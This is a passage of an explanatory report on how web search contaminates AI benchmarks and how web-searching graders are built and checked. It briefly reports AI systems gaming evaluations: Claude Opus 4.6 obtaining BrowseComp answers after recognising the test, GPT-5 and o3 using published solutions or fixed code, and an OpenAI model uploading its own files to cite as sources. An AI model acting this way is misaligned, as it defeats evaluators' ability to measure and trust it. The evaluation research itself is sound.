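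|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| HLE (medical) | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

Finding a page with the answer clearly helped the agent. On MedMCQA, its provisional answers were correct 19% of the time just before it found such a page and 79% just after. These figures exaggerate the jump, because having no provisional answer counted as wrong. Some pages listed the options in a different order, so the agent at first copied the wrong letter.

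Links alone had no consistent effect on scores. Agents scored higher on four benchmarks and lower on two when the search results included a suspicious link. Matching web addresses, as Scale AI's program did, can therefore show that an agent was exposed to a leak but not that it benefited.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, with the highest figure on HLE. This appears to be the gap between the score on all 149 HLE questions and the score on the 77 without any suspicious link. But the agent found the answers to only three of the 149, which could add at most 2 points. On MedXpertQA, search raised the score by 12 points, although the agent found answers to fewer than 1% of the questions. The detector misses some leaks (it caught 83% in a check on Medbullets), but far too few to explain that gain. On MedMCQA, leaving out the questions with leaked answers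 would lower the score from 87.3% to about 85%.

A grader that searches the web can also find these copies. It then appears to check the agent's answer against the web, but in effect checks it against the copied answer key, which may be outdated. In studies that use public question sets, as Badshah and colleagues' study did, this could inflate the grader's agreement with human labels, because those labels are based on the same key.

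### Anthropic's review of BrowseComp

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 contains a correction dated March 6, 2026. An improved detection program had flagged 11 unintended solutions in a setup where several agents worked together on the 1,266 questions of BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and ran the 11 questions again. The agents still got 8 right, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered it to 85.94%.

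According to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark* (2026), the model also obtained answers deliberately, after recognizing that it was taking BrowseComp.

The same review of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 also flagged 11 solutions in the multi-agent setup, but Anthropic reports that only 5 were still correct on the second attempt. The score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. (That corresponds to seven lost answers, although the rerun accounts for only six.)

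Anthropic's reruns are harder to interpret than Scale AI's because Anthropic reran only questions that the agents had answered correctly, so chance could only lower the score. An agent that can solve a question without help four times in five will, on average, fail one rerun in five. Scale AI selected questions by the sources retrieved, whether or not the answer was correct, so chance could raise or lower the score.

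For single agents, Anthropic marked the newly flagged answers (3 for Opus and 9 for Sonnet) as wrong without a rerun. This slightly favors the multi-agent setup in comparisons with single agents.

For HLE, Anthropic used a list of blocked sites, had a model review every log for signs of leaked answers, and had people check the cases the model flagged. An improved version of this process later found three more cases, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. A reviewed score may therefore still include undetected leaks, though in these examples the corrections were small.

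### Searches that leave pages behind

Anthropic's account of the BrowseComp review also describes leaks caused by the testing itself. Some commercial websites automatically turn a visitor's search into a lasting page with the query in its address, and search engines can then index that page. An agent that searches such a site for part of a test question leaves its guess where later agents can find it. Even without the answer, the page can show how an earlier agent broke down the problem. One agent correctly concluded from such pages that other agents had already searched for the same puzzle.

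Each round of testing can thus change the web that the next round uses. A list of blocked addresses can't stay complete, because new searches create new addresses.

A web-searching grader might leave more misleading traces, because its queries often contain the claim it is checking. For example, if it searches a trade directory for "Tomas Reke chief executive Norrland Pumps", the directory might turn those words into a page title. A later grader that reads only snippets could mistake the title for confirmation. None of these audits looked for such cases, so this is only a possibility.

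Audits also change the web. Han and colleagues asked for several copies of HLE to be removed or restricted, so a repeat of their audit might find fewer. They also published their complete logs, but warned that shared logs can spread a benchmark's contents further. Publishing raw search responses, as Tao and colleagues suggest, carries the same risk. A tester could reduce this risk by giving the logs only to researchers who ask for them.

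### Solutions that don't come from the test

Contamination can occur even when a model doesn't find a copy of the test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, uses the broader term *solution contamination* for cases in which a model "accesses information that improperly reveals the solution to an evaluation task". The information may come from the web or from the test environment. For example, CAISI once left a solution in a configuration file that agents could open. Unlike contamination of training data, solution contamination can affect a model released before the test.

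What counts as improper behavior depends on the real situation that the test imitates. NIST judges a model's behavior by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule. Otherwise, a model that looks up the solution could score higher than one that solves the task as intended.

CAISI searched its old logs for such cases and had people confirm them. On Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from past security competitions, GPT-5 used published solutions to solve a challenge three times, and o3 did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix old software bugs, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the code where the bug was already fixed. This is also temporal leakage, because the newer code dates from after the point in time that the task represents, although nobody had copied it from the test.

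### Forecasting events that have already happened

Temporal leakage is a particular problem in tests of forecasting. Waiting to see whether an agent's forecast was right may take months or years, so many researchers use *backtests*. They choose a past date, limit the agent's search to pages from before that date, and ask about later events whose outcomes they already know.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains why limiting search results by date often fails. Publishers update pages without changing the publication date, pages with old articles also show current headlines, and search engines can't always determine when a page first appeared. A search limited to January through September 2024 returned a page dated January 14 that highlighted Nihon Hidankyo's Nobel Peace Prize, which was not announced until October.

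Even old pages can leak later information through their ranking, because a search engine selects them with its current methods and data. A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 returned results about US politics, although the date had no strong political association until 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Paleka and colleagues treat these examples as strong hints rather than proof, since nobody can check what the search engine would have returned at the time. A filter that checks each page separately can't detect this leak. Older ranking models or plain word matching would avoid it, but they would probably return worse evidence.

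A question's inclusion in a backtest can also give away its answer. In 2021 a tester might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a backtest in 2025 includes that question, the answer must be no, because a "yes" couldn't have been known until 2026, when she would have turned 100. At least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset had resolved early in this way.

Limiting the search also doesn't remove what the model learned in training. According to *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), backtest scores alone can't show how much this knowledge inflates them, however many questions the test contains. Even a partial leak can improve a score substantially. The *Brier score*, for example, is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If an agent would give an event a probability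 of 40% without a leak, and the event happens, its score is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. If a leak moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, three quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0.

### How much gets past a date filter

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often date limits fail, using 393 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The researchers searched Google and DuckDuckGo for pages from before each question opened and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model then rated each page for later information.

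| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that reveals the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The rates for questions are high partly because the researchers collected so many pages. The 93 questions in their forecasting test each had at least one page that revealed the answer, but the average was only 2.6 such pages, so an agent that opens ten pages could miss them all. The model's ratings also contain errors. They matched people's ratings on 76% of 134 pages, though most disagreements were between neighboring ratings.

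Leaks were more common for older dates. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025. The simplest explanation is that publishers had more time to change the older pages. In one case, the filter returned a missile database from 2017 whose maintainers had added launches through 2023. In another, a 2016 article contained no later information, but a link beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Checking the date on the page itself doesn't always help either. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

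In the forecasting test, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.244 with no documents, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. It scored 0.242 with documents that contained no later information and 0.108 with documents that had major leaks. The 0.108 is close to a worst case, because the researchers chose questions with a direct leak and gave the model only the leaking pages.

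*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic mixture. Four models answered 300 questions about events from March to September 2026. They had no search results, date-limited results, or date-limited results that another model had also screened for later information. The screening model saw neither the question nor the answer. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Model | No search results | Date limit and screening | Date limit only |
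|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.45 | 56.10 | 72.45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.45 | 58.09 | 73.21 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.23 | 60.79 | 73.44 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.07 | 58.93 | 72.03 |

Scores were 13 to 16 points higher without the screening. On the main benchmark, the best of 27 model setups scored only 11 points above the worst, so filtering could affect a score more than the choice of model. But leaks did not account for the whole increase. The screening removed almost 60% of the results, including announcements of future events that a forecaster could legitimately have read. It also made mistakes, such as rejecting a September 2025 page for being later than April 2026.

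A model and human reviewers still found later facts in 137 of 10,000 screened results, or 1.37%. In the comparison of the four models, each attempt at a question used seven or eight screened results on average. If these leaks were spread evenly across attempts, about one attempt in ten would include at least one.

A date filter that works correctly can also let the answer through if the tester sets the wrong date. For a question about the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix, the dataset gave June 8 as the day the result became known, so the filter allowed pages dated June 7 or earlier. A race report from June 7 named the top three drivers. One setup of GPT-5.3 Codex found the report and gave the right answer in all three attempts, while another didn't search and was wrong every time.

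In addition to the date limit and screening, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) applies the cutoff date to the agent's other tools and blocks the agent from opening the sites that publish the outcomes.

### Why a grader needs a different rule

All of these safeguards are meant for the agent. They would prevent a web-searching grader from doing its job, because a grader without a stored outcome must read pages from after the agent's cutoff to find out what happened. Ma and colleagues had verified outcomes, which they hid from the agents and used only for scoring.

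Suppose a tester asks an agent to predict on March 1 who will be chief executive of Norrland Pumps on March 10. The same page can then be a leak for the agent and good evidence for the grader:

| Evidence | For the agent | For the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Company page from February naming Vale | Allowed | Too old to settle the question |
| Announcement of March 9 that Reke has taken over | Leak | Direct evidence |
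| Article from April saying that Reke took over on March 9 | Leak | Good evidence, despite its later date |
| Page from September naming Reke's successor | Leak | True, but about the wrong date |

The rule for the agent depends on when information became available, while the rule for the grader depends on the time a statement describes. The grader should accept evidence of any age but use only statements that apply to the as-of date. A search engine's date limit can't enforce this because it filters pages by when they supposedly appeared. A limit of March 10 would exclude the April article and keep the February page.

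Some of the worst leaks in El Lahib and colleagues' audit would be useful to a grader. The updated missile database leaked the answer to a forecasting question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, but a grader could use it to confirm the outcome. Later sources matter even more when the correct answer is that something did not happen, because only a source published after the deadline, such as a complete timeline, can establish that.

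The rule is hardest to apply when someone later revises a figure. Paleka and colleagues mention that Enron drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer show the original numbers. If the tester wants to know what Enron reported for 2000 at the time, the original figure is correct and the grader should ignore the revision. But the revision is better evidence of what the company actually earned that year. An as-of date doesn't settle which the tester meant, so the tester has to specify it in the question.

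## How AI developers and forecasters use web-searching graders

Ordinary conversations have no answer key, so a developer that tests a model on them needs another way to find factual errors. OpenAI uses web-searching graders for this and describes them in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. How much an outsider can check varies a good deal from card to card.

### The graders in the GPT-5 card

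OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which a language model with web access looked for major and minor factual errors in answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The share of claims with errors was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model, than for its predecessor o3, and 78% fewer of its answers had a major error. For the faster gpt-5-main, the reductions compared with GPT-4o were 26% and 44%.

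The other procedure uses public prompts from FActScore and from LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers. The grader is o3, and the card includes its full instructions. First, o3 lists the claims relevant to the prompt, each as a sentence that makes sense alone, and skips fiction and repetition. OpenAI then divides the claims into batches of ten and gives each batch to another instance of o3, with the original prompt and answer. This instance may search the web up to three times per claim. It marks each claim as true, false or unsure, and must supply web addresses, excerpts and a short explanation. An answer with 100 claims, the most the instructions provide for, could involve up to 300 searches.

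Giving the grader the whole answer partly protects against mistakes in splitting it into claims. If o3 turns "She has doubled the firm's exports" into a claim about the wrong person, evidence against that claim counts as an error only if it also contradicts what the agent wrote. But when claims are graded in batches, the grader may use one source for several of them, so an outdated page about Norrland Pumps could lead it to fail half a batch.

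The grader's instructions have placeholders for the prompt, the answer and the claims, but not for a date. If o3 checks "Ingrid Vale is chief executive" a week after the agent wrote it, the instructions don't direct it to consider whether the claim was true when written. The required excerpts would help someone trace any resulting mistake, but the record has no field for when the grader opened the page, and the card includes no completed records.

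When the tested model has no web access, OpenAI also tells the grader to ignore statements such as "no reliable information is available on the web", even if they are false. That seems fair, since the model couldn't search the web, but it means that error rates with and without browsing come from slightly different tests.

### Fewer errors or fewer details

On the public prompts, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, both with and without browsing. The gap is so large that the grader is unlikely to have produced all of it, though several choices in the evaluation could have made it larger or smaller.

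The error rate depends on how "unsure" verdicts are counted. If the grader marks 16 claims as true, 1 as false and 3 as unsure, the error rate is 5% of all claims, 5.9% of the claims with a definite verdict, or 20% if "unsure" counts as an error. The card doesn't specify which rule OpenAI used.

Another problem is that o3 graded its own answers as well as those of its successors. It may have passed its own mistakes because it made the same factual errors when checking them, which would understate GPT-5's advantage. It may also have missed subtler mistakes by a stronger model, which would overstate that advantage. A second grader from another developer would have helped show which effect was larger.

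A claim-level error rate also rewards caution. Unlike F1@K, it has no term for how much correct information an answer contains, so a model can lower its rate by leaving out doubtful details. The same card includes a test where this is harder. SimpleQA asks for one particular fact at a time and has stored answers. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking gave a wrong answer to 40% of the questions and o3 to 46%, and they got 55% and 54% right. That is a reduction in errors of about 13%, compared with over 80% on the long answers. The questions are different, so the results don't contradict each other. But they suggest that some of the improvement on long answers came from better choices about what to include, rather than from knowing more facts. (For a user, that may be just as valuable.)

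### What 75% agreement implies

OpenAI checked the grader for ChatGPT conversations by having people independently assess the claims it had extracted. They agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements, found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did, and concluded that the grader was good enough to use.

The 75% agreement is hard to interpret because the card doesn't give the number of claims, how OpenAI selected them or how many were wrong. It would be worse than the 82% expected by chance if the people and the grader each marked 10% of the claims as wrong, but would correspond to a κ of 0.5 if each marked half as wrong.

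The people and the grader disagreed on a quarter of the sampled claims. If the only labels were "right" and "wrong", exactly one side marked each of those claims wrong. If each side had marked 12.5% of the sample wrong, they could not have marked any of the same claims. So either the sample contained a much higher share of suspicious claims, or the people and the grader had very different ideas of what counts as an error. The first seems more likely, since a developer would have good reason to check doubtful claims. In that case, the 75% agreement rate is weak evidence of how often they would agree on ordinary claims.

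Like the inspection for SAFE, this one covered only disagreements, so it missed any mistakes that the grader and people shared. It also missed errors in sentences that the grader never extracted as claims. A grader that finds more real errors than people do may also raise more false alarms, and the card gives no rate for those.

### What a 60% reduction means

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT's models, used a web-searching grader on three sets of difficult prompts. The first set represents conversations with many factual claims, the second comes from conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models, and the third consists of hard medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's were over 60% lower on the third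 set and roughly 30% lower on the other two.

The card's section on these tests doesn't include the grader's error rate, the dates of its searches or the evidence it found. Only some kinds of grading error distort a relative figure. Suppose the grader marks 10% of the older model's claims as wrong and 4% of the newer model's, a 60% reduction. The table shows what the true rates would be under different assumptions about the grader.

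| Grader | Older model's true error rate | Newer model's true error rate | True reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10% | 4% | 60% |
| Catches 70% of wrong claims, never flags correct ones | 14.3% | 5.7% | 60% |
| Catches 70% of wrong claims, flags 3% of correct ones | 10.4% | 1.5% | 86% |
| Catches 70% of the older model's wrong claims but 40% of the newer model's, never flags correct ones | 14.3% | 10% | 30% |

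Missed errors cancel out if the grader misses the same share for both models. False alarms make the improvement look too small, because they add about the same amount to both rates. The last row is the most worrying. A better model may make fewer obvious mistakes, so its remaining errors are harder to catch, and the grader then counts the errors it misses as improvement. Human labels for a few hundred claims from each model would show whether this happened.

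When answers are graded could also affect the result. If OpenAI graded saved answers from the older model alongside new ones, any fact that changed in between would count against the older model only. OpenAI could avoid this by grading each answer on the day it was written, and could report this in one line of the card.

The choice of prompts probably matters less here, because Sol's reduction was about the same on all three sets. One set consists of conversations that users reported, which are by design ones where earlier models did badly, and this favors a newer model with different weaknesses. If that were the main reason for Sol's improvement, the reduction should have been larger on that set.

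Combining these reductions into one overall figure would also be a mistake, because the GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 cards compare different pairs of models on different prompts, perhaps with different graders. For its tests of disallowed content, OpenAI warns that graders, datasets and other details change over time, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable. The same caution makes sense for factual errors.

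### Errors that users have reported

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses conversations that users had flagged for factual errors to measure whether the model's new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat a reported one. The section on this test doesn't name the grader or specify whether it searches the web.

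The grader could measure repeated errors without a search by comparing the new answer with the user's report. The report then acts as a kind of reference answer, which can be wrong or go out of date. Suppose a user reports the statement "Tomas Reke runs Norrland Pumps" as an error in February, but it has become true by September. A model that then says Reke runs the company would appear to repeat an old mistake. To prevent this, someone would have to check each report and record the date for which it was correct.

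The other measure is sensitive to length, because each additional claim could be wrong. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI added to the card later in September, made substantially fewer factual errors than their predecessors on the reported conversations. On HealthBench, a separate test of health questions, their answers were about 45% and 35% shorter, respectively. If their answers shrank as much on the reported conversations, part of the improvement came from saying less. Astra's answers on HealthBench were as long as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, so shorter answers don't seem to explain its result. OpenAI adjusts its HealthBench scores for length, and a similar adjustment for factual errors, or an error rate per claim, would show whether the models improved for reasons other than length.

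The table compares what the three cards include in their accounts of these tests.

| Test | Grader | Comparison with people | Grader's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ChatGPT conversations | Language model with web access | 75% agreement | Not included |
| GPT-5, public prompts | o3 with web access | Not included | Printed in full |
| GPT-5.6, three sets of prompts | Language model with web access | Not included | Not included |
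| GPT-6 Astra, reported conversations | Not named | Not included | Not included |

An outsider could therefore rebuild only the test on public prompts, and would have to run new searches to do it. Privacy is a good reason not to publish the ChatGPT conversations, but a weaker reason to leave out the grader's instructions or its rate of false alarms.

Setup mistakes can affect published results. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because the original run was misconfigured. The card's dated change log shows readers that the scores changed, but they could hardly have found the mistake themselves.

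The evidence behind a verdict also needs checking because an agent may have created it. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI shares new cases of 'concerning behaviour' in its AI* that one of OpenAI's models tried to put its own files on the internet just to cite them as sources. A grader that only opens cited pages could have accepted such a file as support. Requiring sources to predate the agent's run would block this particular trick.

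### Tests that do without a search

Developers can avoid many of these problems by asking questions with fixed answers. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial web version of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested the model's factual knowledge on three benchmarks without web search or other tools. This restriction applies to the model answering the questions. A grader could still be allowed to search, but it wouldn't need to if it had a reliable answer key.

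Each answer counts as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and the main result is the *net score*, the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones. On 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's own set of difficult questions, 60.1% of Mythos Preview's answers were correct, 12.9% were uncertain and the remaining 27.0% were incorrect, for a net score of 33.1. A guess that has a probability *p* of being right changes the net score by *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so guessing raises the net score on average only if *p* is above one half. This discourages bluffing, but it also doubles the effect of marking a correct answer as incorrect. On a test of 100 questions, that error lowers the net score by two points, while the share of correct answers falls by one.

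Promptfoo, a tool developers use to test their own applications, has an option that lets a grader search the web only when needed. The developer writes a rubric, which describes what a good answer must contain, and the grader can search if the rubric concerns current facts. This saves money when most rubrics are about tone or format.

Letting the grader search also makes the wording of the rubric more important. "Names the current chief executive of Norrland Pumps" gives the grader a reason to search, whereas "Names Ingrid Vale as chief executive" already contains an answer, so the grader may just compare the names and miss that Vale has left. A grader may also skip the search under either wording if it is already confident of the answer. Developers should at least record which verdicts involved a search.

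### Deciding how a forecasting question turned out

In forecasting tests, an agent states a probability that something will happen by a deadline, and a web-searching grader later finds out whether it did, which forecasters call *resolution*. The grader needs pages published after the forecast, which would be temporal leakage if the agent saw them. The test scores every agent against the grader's verdict.

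The effect of wrong resolutions on the Brier score is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose an agent's probabilities are well calibrated, so that events to which it gives 70% happen 70% of the time. Let *B* be its true average score and *e* the share of questions that the grader resolves the wrong way, regardless of the forecast. On average,

observed score = *e* + (1 − 4*e*)*B*.

With *e* = 5%, an agent with a true score of 0.10 gets 0.13, and one with 0.15 gets 0.17. Both scores are worse, and the gap between them shrinks by a fifth, from 0.05 to 0.04. An agent that always says 50% gets 0.25 however the grader resolves the questions, so resolution errors make agents that never commit to an answer look better by comparison.

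The errors probably lean toward "no", because a grader that finds no report of an event tends to conclude that it didn't happen, even if the grader searched too early or missed the page. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the grader wrongly resolves 20 real events as "no". An agent that gave each of those events 90% scores 0.81 on those questions instead of 0.01, which worsens its average on the test by 0.016. An agent that gave them 10% improves its average by the same amount. The gap between the two agents shifts by 0.032 in favor of the one that considered the events unlikely.

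Waiting for late reports helps, but it can also skew scores calculated before every question has resolved. A grader can resolve a question as "yes" as soon as it finds good evidence, but it must wait until after the deadline, and often somewhat longer, to resolve one as "no". Suppose 20 of 100 events happen, and one agent gives every event 60% while another gives every event 20%. When only the 20 "yes" questions have resolved, the first agent's Brier score is 0.16 and the second's is 0.64, where lower is better. Once all 100 have resolved, the first has 0.32 and the second 0.16. The tester should therefore choose which questions to score by their deadlines, not by whether the grader has already resolved them.

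Unclear wording causes disputes that more searching cannot settle. Take the question "Will Norrland Pumps have a new chief executive by March 10?" and suppose that an acting chief executive takes over on March 9 and the board confirms him in April. Two careful graders could find the same announcement and disagree about whether he counts. Running several graders and looking for split verdicts is an inexpensive way to find such questions, although graders built on the same model may all interpret a question the same way. If the tester decides to drop a question, it should do so before seeing the forecasts, so that it cannot select the questions on which its own agent did badly.

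Revised official figures, as in the Enron case, are a more predictable source of disputes. Suppose the question is whether Norrland's exports will grow by more than 10% in a year, and the company reports 10.4% in February but corrects this to 9.7% in May. Unless the question specifies which figure counts, a grader that searches in March resolves it as "yes" and one that searches in June resolves it as "no".

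To measure such a grader's accuracy, a tester can have people resolve a sample of the questions without seeing its verdicts. As with other graders, the tester needs separate figures for events the grader missed and events it wrongly reported as having happened, as well as overall agreement, because the two kinds of error favor different kinds of forecasters.
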